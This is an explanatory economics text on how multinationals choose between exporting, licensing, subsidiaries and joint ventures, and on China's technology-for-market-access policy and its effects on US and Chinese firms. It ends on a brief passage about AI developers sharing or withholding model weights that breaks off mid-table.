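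Firms may keep know-how in-house because a licensee could become a competitor. Know-how is also hard to sell, both because of Arrow's disclosure problem and because no contract can cover everything that might go wrong while one side teaches the other. Mansfield, in *Unauthorized Use of Intellectual Property*, adds that a licensee may lack the skills to absorb a sophisticated technology, or may produce defective goods that damage the owner's reputation. Firms license instead when the foreign market is too small to justify a plant, when they lack the money to build one, when they want the other firm's technology in exchange, or when the local government discourages foreign ownership.

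These reasons are incomplete, because a subsidiary's managers and engineers learn the technology as thoroughly as a licensee's do and can quit to start their own firms. Owning the subsidiary therefore protects the know-how only if they have a reason to stay.

### A model in which the partner can leave

*Multinational Firms, Technology Diffusion and Trade* (Ethier and Markusen, 1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1996) offers an explanation for this choice. In its model, a firm develops a product that stays new for two periods, which can be thought of as years, and after that anyone can make it. The foreign country has no intellectual property protection, so anyone who helps make the product in the first year can make it independently in the second. The firm can also break its word, by taking on another partner in the second year.

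In this model, a license covers one product. A subsidiary's staff also share in the profits from every later product the firm develops, as long as neither side breaks the agreement.

Suppose the price abroad is 1 − Q and production costs nothing per unit, but a foreign plant costs 0.02 a year to run. Money earned in the second year is worth 0.9 times as much as money earned in the first. Four firms compete to develop each new product, so the firm has a one-in-four chance of producing the next one. If it makes the product abroad without competition, it earns 0.23 a year, or 0.437 over two years after discounting.

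If exporting costs 0.15 per unit, the firm would earn 0.343 by exporting for two years, so it prefers to produce abroad, where the total profit is 0.437. It can collect all of that profit through a two-year license. In the second year, the licensee would earn 0.23 before the fee if it stayed and 0.127 if it broke away and competed with the firm's exports, so it will pay up to 0.103 to stay. The firm could collect 0.091 by breaking the agreement and licensing a second company instead. A second-year fee of 0.103 therefore keeps both sides to the deal, and the firm collects the rest of the profit through a large first-year fee.

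If exporting costs 0.30 per unit, the firm's exports are a weaker threat, and a licensee that broke away would earn 0.168. The licensee would therefore pay at most 0.062 to stay. The firm could get 0.091 from somebody else, so there is no second-year fee that both sides would honor.

A subsidiary can solve this problem. The firm takes only 0.091 in the second year and leaves the staff 0.139. The staff could earn 0.029 more by leaving, but they would lose their share of future products. To make that share worth 0.029, the firm has to let them keep a total of about 0.024 from each product. The firm earns 0.413.

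When exporting is even more expensive, keeping the staff loyal costs too much. The firm does better to license one company in the first year and another in the second, even though the two will compete.

| Cost of exporting a unit | What a partner earns in the second year by leaving | The firm's best choice | The firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.098 | Export in both years | 0.447 |
| 0.15 | 0.127 | One license for both years | 0.437 |
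| 0.30 | 0.168 | Subsidiary | 0.413 |
| 0.45 | 0.214 | A different licensee each year | 0.394 |

Ethier and Markusen also found that a firm may export in the first year and license in the second, when the know-how is about to become common.

The choice also depends on how much of the product's value lies in knowledge, because someone who has learned the technology can more easily go into business alone when a plant costs little to run. When exporting costs 0.30, the firm uses a two-year license if a plant costs 0.05 a year to run, a subsidiary if it costs 0.02, and a different licensee each year if it costs nothing. Research competition also affects the choice. When eight firms instead of four race to develop each product, the staff have less reason to expect another success, and the firm switches from a subsidiary to a series of licenses.

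The model explains internalization by the promise of future products rather than by share ownership, so a licensee with a credible promise of the firm's next products would have the same reason to stay loyal. The two-year license requires the licensee to pay 0.344 in the first year, when the product earns only 0.23, so it must be able to borrow.

### How much weak patent protection matters

In a 1991 survey, Mansfield asked 94 large American manufacturers in six industries about the danger that Ethier and Markusen describe. The firms said whether each of 16 countries, most of them developing, protected intellectual property too weakly for three kinds of deal.

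| | Average of the six industries | Chemicals, including drugs | Machinery firms, about Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to send the newest technology to a wholly owned subsidiary | 22 percent | 38 percent | 39 percent |
| Too weak to put advanced technology into a joint venture | 23 percent | 37 percent | 65 percent |
| Too weak to license the newest technology to an unrelated firm | 27 percent | 50 percent | 73 percent |

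The firms trusted their own subsidiaries more than licensees, but by only five percentage points on average. Most firms that would not license their newest technology in a country would not send it to their own plant there either. Owning the plant helps more in chemicals, where local firms can easily copy a product, than in metals, where a competitor would also need expensive equipment and other skills. Some metals firms in Brazil could put sensitive technology into sealed "black boxes".

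Firms worried more about protection when a facility would do more advanced work. On average, 20 percent said that the strength of protection strongly affected whether they would invest in sales outlets, compared with 32 percent for simple assembly, 59 percent for making complete products and 80 percent for research laboratories.

The firms' investments are harder to connect with these answers. Mansfield compared American investment across countries, controlling for factors such as population, income and taxes, and found no statistically significant link with the strength of protection. One possible reason is that much of the investment went into sales outlets and assembly, where protection matters little. But data on 11 chemical companies also showed little or no relationship between protection and the kind of facilities they built. In a small sample of technologies, firms sent somewhat newer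 ones to countries with stronger protection, but Mansfield considered the sample too small to be more than suggestive.

Patents also protect innovations less than the survey answers might suggest. Mansfield cites an earlier study of successful patented innovations in which competitors had imitated 60 percent within four years. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by about 30 percent in prescription drugs, but by only 10 percent in chemicals and 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Strengthening a country's patent law should therefore have the largest effect on the technology that drug companies send there, and a small effect in most other industries.

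### When local rivals attract better technology

A multinational that faces weak competitors abroad can earn good profits there with old technology. Wang and Blomström (1992), in *Foreign investment and technology transfer*, argued that stronger local firms can therefore attract more technology. In their model, customers buy more from the subsidiary the further its technology is ahead of local firms', and newer technology costs more to transfer. When local firms learn and narrow the gap, the subsidiary loses sales, and its parent has more to gain from sending better technology.

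In the earlier market, the price is 32 − Q and two firms with identical products compete on price. A subsidiary with a cost of 17 per unit earns 36 against a local firm with a cost of 20. With a newer process that cuts its cost to 14, it would earn 72, a gain of 36. If the local firm improves its own process and cuts its cost to 17, the subsidiary earns nothing with its present process and 45 with the newer one. If the transfer costs 40, the parent sends the newer process only after the local firm has improved.

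This result depends on how firms compete. If each firm chose its output instead, as in the Cournot model, the newer process would be worth 28 to the subsidiary before the local firm improved and 24 afterward. A stronger rival would then reduce the motive to transfer technology, because the subsidiary would sell fewer units and so save less from the newer process.

The available evidence favors Wang and Blomström. Blomström and Kokko (1993), in *Policies to Encourage Inflows of Technology through Foreign Multinationals*, studied American-owned manufacturing subsidiaries in 33 countries in 1982. They measured technology by the subsidiaries' royalty and license payments and imports of American machinery, and local competition by investment per worker among all other manufacturers in the country. Where this investment was higher by 10 percent of its average, subsidiaries received about 10 percent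 more technology per employee.

Blomström and Kokko also studied rules that require foreign firms to buy parts locally, limit their imports or hire a minimum number of local workers. Where more firms faced these rules, subsidiaries paid less for technology. Rules that directly required technology, such as an obligation to use the most advanced methods available, had no clear effect.

This evidence comes from a single year, and investment per worker is an imperfect measure of competition. It is also higher in rich countries with skilled workers, where technology is easier to transfer. American subsidiaries paid $1,234 per employee for technology in developed countries and $187 in developing ones. When Blomström and Kokko adjusted for this difference and for the mix of industries, the link between investment and license payments weakened but remained statistically significant. The payments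 may also be a misleading measure of technology transfer, because companies can use royalties to move profits out of countries with high taxes.

### What the parent sends to its own plant

A firm that owns its foreign plant still has to decide which parts of the work to teach it. *International Trade, Foreign Direct Investment, and Technology Spillovers* (Keller, 2009) describes a model in which a plant abroad can either make a component itself or import it from the parent. Each task in making a component brings a problem that the parent has to help solve from a distance. If the parent's explanation fails for any task, the component is useless.

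Suppose the explanation succeeds 95 percent of the time for each task, and importing a component adds 20 percent to its cost. A component with three tasks costs about 17 percent more to make abroad, because some units are wasted, so the subsidiary makes it. A component with four tasks costs 23 percent more, so the parent makes it and ships it. If importing added 40 percent, the subsidiary would make components with up to six tasks. The most complicated work stays at home even though the subsidiary poses no competitive threat to the parent.

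Hovhannisyan tested how subsidiaries' abilities affect whether they receive technology as know-how or inside goods, using data on American companies in 47 countries and seven manufacturing industries in 1999 and 2004. The study compared what subsidiaries paid their parents for know-how with what they paid for goods to process further. Subsidiaries that were further behind their parents in productivity received more of their technology inside goods. On average, a 10 percent larger productivity gap reduced the share of know-how by 5 percent.

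Intel's plants in Asia fit this pattern. For 25 years, the company shipped chips to China for assembly and testing. In October 2010, it opened a factory there that could make chips and, at about the same time, an assembly plant in Vietnam.

The direction of causation is uncertain, because receiving more know-how also makes a subsidiary more productive. Hovhannisyan also had only totals for each country and industry. About half of the royalties were for industrial processes, and the rest were for things such as trademarks.

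These findings are consistent with Wang and Blomström because the two studies concern different gaps. A parent has more reason to send new technology when local rivals are close behind its subsidiary, and it can send that technology as know-how more easily when the subsidiary is close behind the parent. Skilled local engineers help narrow both gaps.

### How ownership shares affect a joint venture

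Governments often require foreign firms to share ownership with a local partner, as China did with carmakers, in the hope that the partner will learn from them. The partner's stake changes how much the foreign firm wants to teach. Müller and Schnitzer (2003), in *Technology Transfer and Spillovers in International Joint Ventures*, modeled this effect for a multinational and a state-owned partner.

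Suppose a project earns 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. By transferring technology, the multinational can raise the chance of success to q, at a cost of q² that the partners share according to their stakes. If the project succeeds, the partner also learns something it can use elsewhere, which is worth up to S. The amount it gains depends on its stake. This is a spillover, meaning that the partner doesn't pay for the knowledge. Each unit it gains costs the multinational β units of profit. Before the transfer, the government sets a tax T on a successful project. A multinational with a share α then chooses the q at which

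2q = 1 − T − βS(1 − α)/α

With S at 0.2 and α at one half, a spillover that cost the multinational as much as it gave the partner (β = 1) would reduce q by 0.1 if the tax stayed the same. But the government now has a reason to lower the tax, because it also gains from the spillover and a lower tax makes the multinational transfer more.

| Ownership and spillover | Tax | Chance of success | Host country earns |
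|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational owns everything | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Equal shares, no spillover | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Equal shares, β = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.184 |
| Equal shares, β = 1 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Equal shares, β = 3 | −0.133 | 0.267 | 0.107 |

When the partner's gain equals the multinational's loss, the government cuts the tax by just enough to cancel the spillover's effect on technology transfer. The spillover increases the transfer when the partner gains more than the multinational loses, which could happen if the partner used what it learned in a market where the multinational doesn't sell. When the multinational loses three times what the partner gains, the government has to pay a subsidy, and the host country would have earned more by letting the multinational own the whole project.

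A government that owns part of the project has a reason to keep taxes down, so a joint venture can appeal even to the multinational, although in this example the multinational earns slightly more with full ownership. Müller and Schnitzer found that both sides can also gain from a joint venture when the government sets no tax but can pay for infrastructure that makes the project more valuable. A government with no stake would spend nothing on that infrastructure. In this version, a larger potential spillover leads the government to spend more, and the multinational may transfer more or less technology as a result.

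Evidence from real joint ventures is mixed on whether larger local stakes produce larger spillovers. Müller and Schnitzer cite a 1999 study that found the size of the foreign share made no difference, and another that found larger gains where foreign firms held a minority. A larger local stake gives the partner better access to the technology, but it can also lead the multinational to transfer less of it.

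### When the partner can quit

Ownership stakes in a joint venture matter less if the local partner can leave with what it has learned. Van Long, Soubeyran and Soubeyran (2009), in *Joint Venture Breakup and the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, studied how fast a multinational would choose to teach its partner in that case.

In one of their examples, a product is valuable for 30 periods, say months, and the venture earns 2 a month for each unit of knowledge it has. Teaching h units in a month costs h²/2, so teaching faster is disproportionately expensive. If the partner couldn't leave, the best plan would be to teach 40 units a month for 20 months, for a total profit of 16,000.

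If the partner can leave the venture without penalty, it gains most by leaving after 15 months. By then it would have 600 units of knowledge and could earn 1,200 a month for the remaining 15 months, or 18,000 in total. To keep the partner, the multinational would have to offer it that much, which is more than the whole venture earns.

The multinational does better by teaching more slowly, because the partner then has less knowledge to leave with. Its best plan is to teach about 17 units of knowledge a month for 26 months and pay the partner to stay that long. The partner receives about 430 units instead of 800. The two sides together earn about 11,200, of which the multinational keeps 3,600.

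Van Long and colleagues showed that the multinational has to teach its partner more slowly only if the partner can't borrow and the multinational can't collect compensation from a partner that leaves. A partner that could borrow would pay for the knowledge as it received it, the way the licensee does in Ethier and Markusen's two-year license. Joint ventures with partners that have little money, in countries with weak courts, should therefore receive the least technology.

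Daewoo, a South Korean company, agreed in 1979 to train workers for Desh Garment in Bangladesh in return for 8 percent of Desh's revenue. Desh canceled the agreement in June 1981, once its staff had learned enough. Desh's output rose from 43,000 shirts in 1980 to 2.3 million in 1987. But Desh also lost know-how, as 115 of the 130 workers Daewoo had trained eventually left to start their own firms.

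Many joint ventures end early. *Joint Venture Instability Under Entry* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2006) cites one study in which about half of 92 ventures had broken up by the sixth year, and another in which the average venture lasted three and a half years. Sometimes the foreign partner is the one that leaves. In India, Honda set up a wholly owned motorcycle subsidiary while it still had a joint venture with Hero, and Pepsi and Gillette also opened subsidiaries that competed with their own joint ventures.

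Banerjee and Mukherjee explain joint venture breakups by growth in demand. In their model, the local partner's resources make the venture cheaper to run than a plant the foreign firm builds alone, but a larger market makes such a plant worthwhile. If the venture's cost advantage is small, the foreign firm sells its stake and competes with its former partner. If the advantage is large, it buys the partner out. In between, it may run its own plant and keep part of the venture. Ventures break up in this model even though the partner never steals technology, so a high breakup rate is poor evidence that local firms learn what they need and leave.

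## What happened when China asked for technology in return for market access?

For decades, China's government let many foreign firms produce and sell there only if they shared technology with a Chinese company, an exchange that economists call "quid pro quo". Firms had to decide how much know-how to give a possible competitor in return for access to the Chinese market. India, Mexico, Turkey, Nigeria and Malaysia have also required foreign firms to take local partners, but China's economy is much larger than any of theirs.

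### From a written rule to an unwritten one

China opened to foreign investors in 1979 with a law on joint ventures. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, report that until 1986 a joint venture was the only legal way for a foreign company to invest there. The foreign partner had to contribute technology, equipment and know-how as part of its stake. In return it got access to Chinese customers and workers. The two sides split profits in proportion to their shares.

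From 1986, the government gradually allowed wholly foreign-owned firms in some industries. Large sums of foreign investment began to arrive only after Deng Xiaoping renewed the reforms in 1992. A catalogue first published in 1995 sorted industries by whether the government encouraged, permitted, restricted or prohibited foreign investment (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018, *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*). Most restricted activities required a joint venture.

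When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it promised to stop making technology transfer a condition of market access. It also fully opened 112 of 424 industries to foreign investors, according to *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, an early presentation of the work by Jiang and colleagues. Foreign firms used the new freedom to shift away from joint ventures, whose share of foreign investment fell from 63 percent in 1997 to 21 percent in 2012, while the share of wholly foreign-owned firms rose from 36 to 77 percent. Annual investment in joint ventures fell much less, from $28 billion to $24 billion.

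Some written rules survived, and as late as 2017 Chinese partners had to own at least half of any car venture. In other industries the pressure became informal. Executives described it as "voluntary is the new mandatory", a phrase that Choi and Shin (2025), in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?*, take from Patrick McGee's book *Apple in China*. Informal pressure is hard to prove because the negotiations are secret, firms gain nothing by complaining in public, and China expects them to keep quiet (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott 2015, *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*). Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott have little doubt that General Electric traded technology for market access when it transferred navigation technology to its aircraft electronics venture.

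Economists disagree about whether these practices broke WTO rules. Lee Branstetter of Carnegie Mellon University argues that China designed its policies to force transfers, while Nicholas Lardy and Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute see no violation. The US government took the first view in 2018 and used it to justify tariffs. A Chinese law in force since 2020 bars officials from forcing technology transfers, and in 2022 China dropped its limit on foreign ownership of passenger-car makers.

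### Why foreign firms agreed

General Motors sold more than 3 million vehicles in China in 2014, about twice as many as in Europe. It did so through 50-50 joint ventures, and gave those ventures the designs of Cadillacs and Buicks.

Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott argue that foreign firms could accept the deal because the rights they transferred usually apply only in China. SAIC, General Motors' partner in Shanghai, shares the rights to make certain models in China but can't sell those models in the United States. Patent ownership follows the same pattern. When a Chinese firm and a foreign firm jointly own a patent in China, there is almost always either no matching patent abroad or one that names only the foreign firm. Chinese firms that invent something on their own do put their names on the foreign patent.

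Like other limits on where a licensee may use a technology, this one protects designs better than know-how. A foreign firm therefore had to consider that its partner might eventually compete with it abroad. The firm could still gain from the deal, because its rivals would bear part of the loss from that competition.

Suppose two American firms share the market outside China, where the price is 1 − Q, Q is total output, and production costs nothing, so each earns 0.111. A joint venture in China would bring in 0.070, but the Chinese partner would learn the process and start selling outside China too. Each of the three firms would then earn 0.0625 outside China. If both firms form ventures with the same partner, as Volkswagen and General Motors did with SAIC, they split the 0.070 between them.

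| | Second firm stays out of China | Second firm forms a venture |
|---|---|---|
| First firm stays out of China | Each earns 0.111 | First earns 0.0625, second earns 0.1325 |
| First firm forms a venture | First earns 0.1325, second earns 0.0625 | Each earns 0.0975 |

The two firms face the same prisoner's dilemma as the chemical producers did over licensing, so both form ventures and both earn less than if neither had. Even when only one firm forms a venture, it gains 0.021 while its rival loses 0.049, so American firms as a group lose 0.027.

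The United States as a country may still gain, because the new competitor lowers the price and buyers gain 0.059. If more than 46 percent of that gain goes to Americans, it outweighs the firms' loss.

McGee quotes a former Tesla executive as saying that an American company that wins in China doesn't "care if all their US competitors lose".

High-speed rail shows how a buyer can exploit such rivalry. In 2004 China's railway ministry invited bids for fast trains. Foreign companies had to work with a Chinese train maker and transfer technology to it. Siemens held out for a higher price and won nothing, while Kawasaki, Alstom and Bombardier got orders. Siemens returned the next year with a lower price and agreed to transfer technology. In 2015 Indonesia chose a Chinese proposal over a Japanese one for its first high-speed line, and the Qingdao factory that had been Kawasaki's partner built the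 trains. China's offer of a loan without an Indonesian state guarantee also mattered a lot, so Japan might have lost the contract even if the Chinese train maker had been less capable.

### What the Chinese partners gained

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, formed joint ventures with three foreign firms. 3Com, then a leading American supplier of network equipment, let their 2003 venture use its technology. Siemens contributed its work on a mobile-phone standard in which it had invested $170 million, and the American company Symantec licensed its security software to its venture. Symantec ended its venture in 2012, mainly because it feared that the link with Huawei would harm its standing with the US government.

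Cases like this can't show whether a Chinese firm would have grown anyway. Choi and colleagues therefore combined data on firms' accounts, owners and patents from 1998 to 2013 and identified 176 Chinese firms that formed their first joint venture with a foreign multinational. They matched each with up to four firms in the same broad industry that never formed one and had similar sales, capital, employment, exports and patents. They compared the two groups from five years before the venture to seven years after.

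Sales in the two groups moved together before the ventures began. Four years after they began, the partners' sales had grown by an estimated 31 percent relative to the matched firms, with a margin of error of about 12 to 53 percent. The paper reports this as 27 percent, but its estimate of 0.27 is on a logarithmic scale. By the seventh year the estimated gap was 58 percent. The partners also invested much more than the matched firms, but the evidence that they hired more workers or exported more is weaker.

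Choi and colleagues also measured how closely a Chinese firm's patents resembled its foreign partner's. The score is 0 when the two firms patent in entirely different fields and 1 when they divide their patents among fields in the same proportions. The sample average was 0.22. Four years after a venture began, the partners' scores had risen by 0.14 more than those of the matched firms. Only 106 of the 176 matched groups had enough patents for this test.

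The rise is consistent with the partners having learned from the foreign firms, but it doesn't prove that they did. A company that begins making car engines with a foreign partner will probably start patenting engine parts, whether or not it learned from that partner how to design them.

Another difficulty is that foreign firms don't choose their partners at random. Jiang and colleagues found that they are more likely to choose companies that are larger, younger, more productive, more inventive or subsidized by the government. Choi and colleagues matched firms on size and patents but not on subsidies, so continuing government support may explain part of the partners' growth. Jiang and colleagues allowed for these differences in a broader sample of more than 17,000 partner firms between 1998 and 2007, and also found that partners became more productive and innovative after forming a venture.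 The gains were typically largest when the foreign investor came from the United States, Germany or the United Kingdom.

### Effects on firms outside the ventures

Knowledge also seems to have reached Chinese firms that had no foreign partner. Jiang and colleagues found that joint ventures raised productivity and patenting among other Chinese firms in the same industry and also benefited the ventures' suppliers.

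Choi and colleagues used patent citations to look for signs that technology had spread from the joint ventures to other Chinese firms. For each of 132 multinationals that formed a joint venture, they found a similar one from the same country and field that hadn't. After the ventures began, Chinese firms other than the partners became more likely to cite patents from the multinationals that had formed them. Firms outside China did not, which makes it less likely that those multinationals had simply started producing better inventions.

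They then asked how foreign investment in a Chinese industry related to the performance of American firms in the same industry. They measured exposure as the increase in foreign-backed firms' sales in China between 1999 and 2012, divided by the Chinese industry's total sales in 1998. Each additional percentage point of exposure was associated with sales growth over the whole period that was 0.09 percentage points higher for Chinese firms and 0.11 points lower for American firms. If foreign-backed firms' sales rose by as much as the entire industry had sold in 1998, American firms' growth would be about 11 points lower than if those sales had not risen.

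American firms in the more exposed industries also cut jobs, investment and research relative to others, but there was no clear effect on their patents. The estimates account for the end of uncertainty over American tariffs on Chinese goods at about the same time. Leaving out American firms that had invested in China changed the results little. Firms in other countries also lost sales, though less than American firms did.

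None of this establishes that foreign investment caused the losses, because multinationals may have moved to China in industries that were already becoming uncompetitive in America. To address this, Choi and colleagues used two instrumental variables, factors that should affect foreign investment in China without otherwise affecting American firms. One is the growth of Japanese and Korean multinationals' businesses in India, which should reflect those companies' own reasons for expanding abroad. The other is China's changes to its catalogue of industries open to foreign investors.

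| Change in sales growth for each extra point of exposure | Chinese firms | American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| Using Japanese and Korean investment in India | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Using changes to China's catalogue | +0.15 | −0.28 |

Both methods give larger effects than the simple comparison. The first is more reliable for Chinese firms, because the second uses the catalogue changes, which only weakly predict foreign investment in those firms' industries. But the first method has a weakness, because the industries in which Japanese and Korean firms expanded in India also employed many production workers in America and already faced heavy imports, so new technology might have hurt them anyway. When Choi and colleagues controlled for these characteristics, the results barely changed. They also found no sign that American firms in these industries had been growing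 more slowly between 1993 and 1998.

The main result is less certain for the years before the 2008 financial crisis. From 1999 to 2007, the estimated loss of sales is similar, at 0.09 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero. The loss of jobs remains clear.

The measure of exposure also combines joint ventures with wholly foreign-owned firms, and it includes investors from every country, not just the United States. The industry results are therefore evidence that foreign production in China hurt American firms, but only indirect evidence about the joint ventures that China required.

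### Would the United States have gained from a ban?

These comparisons can't show how the two economies would have developed without the ventures, so Choi and colleagues built a model to estimate that. In each industry, the United States and China each have a leader and a "fringe" firm, which represents the many smaller producers. All four firms sell in both countries. Leaders do research, while fringe firms improve only by catching up with their own country's leader.

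An American leader can form a joint venture with the Chinese leader. The venture avoids shipping costs and hires cheaper Chinese workers, but it is 46 percent less productive than the American leader. The American side gets 54 percent of the profits, which matches the average foreign stake in the data. The two leaders also bargain over a one-time fee. If the American firm is well ahead, the Chinese firm usually pays the fee in return for the chance to learn.

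At the start, American firms are on average almost ten times as productive as Chinese ones. Without a joint venture, a Chinese leader catches up at a rate of 2.4 percent a year, an average wait of about 42 years. With one, the rate is 15.4 percent and the average wait is about six and a half years. Ventures end at a rate of 8 percent a year, so roughly two in three Chinese partners catch up before their venture ends.

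The American leader considers the profit it will lose to a stronger Chinese competitor, and the fee makes up for some of that loss. But the leader ignores the losses of the American fringe firm and the effect on wages across the country when many leaders move production abroad.

Choi and colleagues used the model to compare actual history with a scenario in which new American joint ventures in China were banned from 1999. The table shows the present value of US real income over time, as a share of its value without the ban.

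| | Ventures allowed | Ventures banned from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' profits from their own sales | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| Leaders' profits from ventures | 0.008 | 0 |
| Leaders' fees from Chinese partners | 0.005 | 0 |
| Fringe firms' profits | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Wages | 0.888 | 0.914 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.019 |

The ban cuts leaders' profits by 22 percent, so they have good reason to form ventures. Fringe firms' profits rise by 4.9 percent, but American companies as a group are still worse off. The country gains because real wages rise by 2.9 percent. Choi and colleagues attribute this to leaders keeping more production at home, American firms doing more research over the long run, and the United States keeping its advantage in the industries where it was furthest ahead.

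In the model, joint ventures have two opposite effects on American research. A leader with a better product can charge a higher fee when it forms a venture, which encourages research. But once the venture exists, the partner may catch up at any time, so a new invention is worth less. A ban on joint ventures therefore lowers American research at first and raises it later.

Under the ban, welfare, measured as a permanent change in consumption, rises by 1.2 percent in the United States and falls by 10.3 percent in China. American consumption is lower than it would have been without the ban for about 20 years, because leading firms immediately lose their profits and fees from China.

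Choi and colleagues also tried other policies.

| Policy | Change in US welfare | Change in Chinese welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all new ventures from 1999 | +1.2 percent | −10.3 percent |
| Ban them from 1999 only where the American leader is far ahead | +1.3 percent | −10.3 percent |
| Allow ventures, but partners learn nothing directly from them | +3.2 percent | −5.3 percent |
| Ban all new ventures from 2025 | −0.7 percent | −2.5 percent |

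The United States gains most when American firms can use Chinese workers and reach Chinese customers without teaching their partners. This suggests that the damage came from transferring technology rather than from producing in China, and it also explains why China insisted on the transfers.

In another experiment, a leader could form a venture only if it compensated its American fringe rival for the lost profit. In the earlier example, the firm would then go ahead only if the venture were worth more than 0.097, instead of 0.049. In the full model, this rule raises US welfare by 1.7 percent, more than a ban does, because it stops many ventures but keeps the most valuable ones. Adding a ban to the rule would lower US welfare by 0.6 percent. The rule would be hard to apply because a government would have to estimate every competitor's future losses.

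The ban limited to industries with large productivity gaps applies where the American leader is at least about twice as productive as the Chinese one. Choi and Shin point out that this ban makes a large lead less valuable to American leaders, so they do less to keep one.

### What the result depends on

The American gain from a ban in 1999 is positive in every check that Choi and colleagues report, ranging from 0.4 to 1.7 percent. The gain is smallest when firms can't do research, so the effect on research accounts for about two thirds of the main estimate. It is also smaller if the initial technology gap is narrower or if American firms receive more of the ventures' profits.

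The paper doesn't report whether its results change with a different discount rate, which matters because the costs of a ban come before the gains. The model discounts the future at 3 percent a year, so consumption 20 years away counts 55 percent as much as consumption now. At 5 percent it would count 37 percent as much, and the gain from a ban would be smaller.

The model also leaves out other countries. In 1999 a Chinese company that couldn't find an American partner might have turned to a German or Japanese one, in which case the ban would have cost American leaders their profits without keeping the technology from China. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that the error could also go the other way. If Japanese firms shared technology partly because they feared that Americans would do so first, an American ban would have made them less eager to share it. Jiang and colleagues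 found that German and British ventures produced some of the largest gains for Chinese partners, which suggests that China had good substitutes for American partners.

Joint ventures are the only form of foreign investment in the model, but many American firms would have responded to a ban by opening wholly owned plants, which can also lose know-how to local competitors. So a ban on joint ventures alone would probably have had less effect than the model predicts.

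The evidence on smaller American firms is too thin for the model because the data cover only publicly listed companies. Choi and colleagues use those companies' share of manufacturing sales to set the size of the leaders, but they use the same companies' lost sales to set the harm to the fringe. The argument about fringe firms is mainly about small private firms, and the harm to them is an extrapolation.

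The Chinese government also does not react in the model. Chinese firms do more research of their own after a ban, though not enough to make up for what they no longer learn from partners. If the government had also increased its research subsidies, China would have lost less and the United States would probably have gained less.

The result for 2025 depends on how much the technology gap has closed. A partner that is already close behind has little left to learn, so a ban on joint ventures mainly costs American firms their sales and profits in China. The gap is an average, and it varies widely between industries. Ford now pays to license battery-cell technology from China's CATL, while American firms are still far ahead in some other industries. The United States has not banned joint ventures in general, but it restricts investment in China in selected technologies, and companies that take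 money under its 2022 CHIPS Act can't make certain investments there.

These figures measure only American welfare. China would lose much more from a ban starting in 1999 than the United States would gain, so the ban would lower the two countries' combined welfare unless American welfare were given a weight of at least 89 percent.

### Did the requirement itself help China?

Chinese firms gained from working with foreign companies, but that doesn't mean China needed to force those companies into joint ventures. Foreign firms might have brought as much technology, or more, if China had let them own their plants outright.

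Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott concluded that China gained from requiring foreign firms to share technology in return for market access. Their model treats the requirement as a tax that foreign investors pay in technology instead of money. A country that starts with little technology of its own gains a lot from such a tax and loses little if others retaliate. In the model, China would keep the policy even if richer countries imposed the same rule on Chinese firms. A small country with this policy would hardly affect how much multinationals spend on research, but China's market is large enough to reduce it. The model estimates that by 2010 the policy had lowered richer countries' stock of knowledge by about 5 percent.

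Their other main estimate is harder to interpret. According to the article, by 2010 Chinese firms had obtained more than half of all the technology they owned from foreign firms. Elsewhere in the article, the figure is more than half of the technology that foreign firms owned in China, which is a different quantity. The researchers inferred the estimate, rather than measuring it directly, by working out how strict the requirement must have been for the model to reproduce actual foreign investment.

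Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott assume that Chinese partners can't use the transferred technology abroad, so foreign firms lose only part of their profits in China. In the model by Choi and colleagues, partners use what they learn to compete worldwide. The patent records support the first view for formal rights, but the losses of American firms in exposed industries fit the second, at least over a longer period.

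Jiang and colleagues found that other Chinese firms in the same industry benefited more after China joined the WTO and relaxed the requirement. They suggest that foreign firms became more willing to bring technology once they trusted the rules more, which is similar to what American manufacturers told Mansfield about patent protection. But China also cut tariffs and strengthened patent protection at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from relaxing the requirement.

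The car industry is the best place to test the policy, because the joint venture rule lasted longest there. Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li (2020) compared the quality of car models in detail and found that a Chinese carmaker's own models tended to be strong in the same respects as those made by its joint venture. However, parts suppliers and workers who changed jobs carried much of the knowledge, so Chinese carmakers would probably have learned a good deal from nearby foreign plants even without sharing ownership of them.

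Howell (2018) reached a more negative conclusion, that joint ventures with foreign firms had weakened Chinese carmakers' own technology. The study looked at how carmakers responded to stricter fuel-economy standards in 2009, which they could meet with more efficient engines or by making smaller, weaker cars. Chinese firms mostly chose weaker cars, and those with foreign joint ventures reduced quality more than those without. A likely reason is the replacement effect, in which a Chinese partner has less to gain from improving its own cars because they might take sales from the Volkswagens or Buicks whose profits it shares.

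This seems to conflict with the evidence that partners in general became more inventive. But the studies measure different things, and a firm can file more patents on adapted foreign designs while its own products fall behind. Cars may also be unusual, because the government guaranteed Chinese partners at least half of a very profitable business. In the model by Choi and colleagues, leading Chinese firms similarly do less research when they can learn from a venture, although they still end up more productive than they would without one.

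Chinese train makers were under more pressure than carmakers were. Their main customer, the railway ministry, wanted faster trains and could order fewer if they didn't improve. This may explain why technology transfer seems to have produced strong Chinese manufacturers sooner in rail than in cars, though two industries are too few to be sure.

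## What do AI developers release, license or withhold, and why?

Chinese train makers learned from foreign firms by building trains with them, but an AI developer can hand over much of its work at once because a trained model is a computer file. The file contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help.

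Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their weights, and OpenAI has licensed most of its technology to Microsoft. These choices differ in how much they help the recipient compete.

| What the developer shares | What the recipient can do | What the recipient still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, through a paid interface | Build products on the model for as long as the developer allows it | Run the model itself or see how it works |
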